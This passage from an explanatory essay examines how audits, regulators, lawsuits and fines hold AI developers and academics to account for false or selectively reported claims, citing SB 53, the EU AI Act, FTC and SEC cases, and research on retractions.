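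The pledges are voluntary, and nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Oddly, companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors might check. Those standards are internal, so a company could pass an audit by setting itself easy ones.

The accord could still be useful if the auditors are allowed to publish their findings. A company that has promised to hire an auditor will find it awkward to explain why the auditor has published nothing after a year. Also, some of the six companies have said much less than Anthropic about working with outside assessors.

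States have moved more slowly towards requiring audits. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required yearly outside audits of large developers, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without that requirement. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, and they can comply by saying that none were.

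*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveys many more proposals, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It warns that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still notoriously hard. A law that requires audits before good tests exist could produce many official-looking reports backed by little evidence. But companies might have little reason to fund better tests until a law requires them.

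The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models, with two main exceptions. They can skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already met the code's conditions, or if they looked early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

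The second exception is understandable because few people can do this work, but it weakens the incentive to look hard. A central pool of assessors like Gujarat's would largely remove the need for the exception. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

### Penalties for developers

The law can also deter false claims by punishing them. In the United States, the most active agencies have been the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

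In March 2024, the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 to settle cases over false claims about their use of AI. Penalties can be far heavier when investors lose money. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed users' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so a developer doesn't have to be publicly traded to face such a case.

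Investors can also sue. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 15 federal class actions over AI-related statements to investors in 2024, up from seven in 2023. Those 15 were a small share of the more than 200 securities class actions filed in 2024.

Two consumer cases are closer to the claims in a release report. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, barely better than chance, because its makers had developed it for academic writing. The company had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, but it paid no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of a later order.

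The other case concerned Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine, agreeing to explain what its measures meant and how it calculated them.

All of these companies were small, and most had made specific claims that someone could prove false. Courts tend to treat a vague boast, such as "our most capable model", as sales talk. The law may therefore encourage companies to replace specific figures with vague praise, which leaves readers worse informed. The law also does little about accurate scores that are selectively reported, unless what was left out would mislead a reasonable buyer or investor.

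California's SB 53 covers safety claims more directly. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety rules. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

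That exception would protect most honest errors, including many that come from weak tests. It would also make it very hard to prosecute a company for a vague claim such as "the risk is low", because the state would have to show that the company had no reasonable basis for it. Prosecuting a company over a factual statement, such as a claim that filters cover every product, would be much easier.

The fine is also small compared with what a large developer could gain. For the invented developer with $50 million at stake, a $1 million penalty would raise the limit on the false-pass rate only from 0.001 to about 0.00102, even if exposure were certain. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which would change little. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,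 whichever is higher, including for giving regulators misleading information. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so it has little record of enforcement. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety rules required. OpenAI argued that the rules required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Precise drafting matters because a company can't clearly break a rule that has two reasonable meanings.

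### Penalties for academics

Academics face different penalties, mostly from journals, employers and funders. A journal can retract a paper, which marks it as unreliable but carries no fine. *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (Van Noorden, 2023) reports that over 8,000 of that year's retractions came from a single publisher, Hindawi, after it discovered large numbers of fake papers and fake reviews. The long-term retraction rate had risen to about one paper in 500.

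Far more papers fail to replicate than are retracted. About half of the social science papers in SCORE failed to replicate, but a failed replication alone is rarely grounds for retraction, and usually shouldn't be, because researchers can do everything properly and still get an unlucky result. If journals retracted every paper that failed to replicate, researchers would have a strong reason to obstruct anyone who tried to replicate their work.

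Papers are mostly retracted for faults more serious than selective reporting. *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications* (Fang, Steen and Casadevall, 2012) reviewed 2,047 retracted papers in biomedicine and the life sciences, and attributed 67% of the retractions to misconduct, including fraud, plagiarism and duplicate publication, and 21% to error. Running five analyses and reporting only the best one would seldom lead to retraction, even though it can raise the false-pass rate more than fourfold.

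A retraction hurts a scientist's career. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by about 10% after a retraction. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but not after an honest mistake. This pattern is sensible because an author who expects the same disgrace for a mistake as for fraud has little reason to admit the mistake.

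Formal findings of misconduct are much rarer than retractions. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by the main federal health agencies, typically announces about a dozen or fewer a year. Common penalties are a few years of supervision or a ban on federal funding. Prison sentences are very rare, but in 2015 a court sentenced Dong-Pyou Han, who had faked results for an HIV vaccine at Iowa State University, to 57 months and ordered him to repay $7.2 million.

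Institutions have made the largest payments. In 2019, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal grants. A former Duke employee had sued on the government's behalf and received $33.75 million of the settlement. US securities law also rewards whistleblowers, usually with 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but doesn't give them a share of any fine. An AI company's employee who knows a safety claim is false therefore has a financial reason to report it if it misled investors, but not if it misled only the public.
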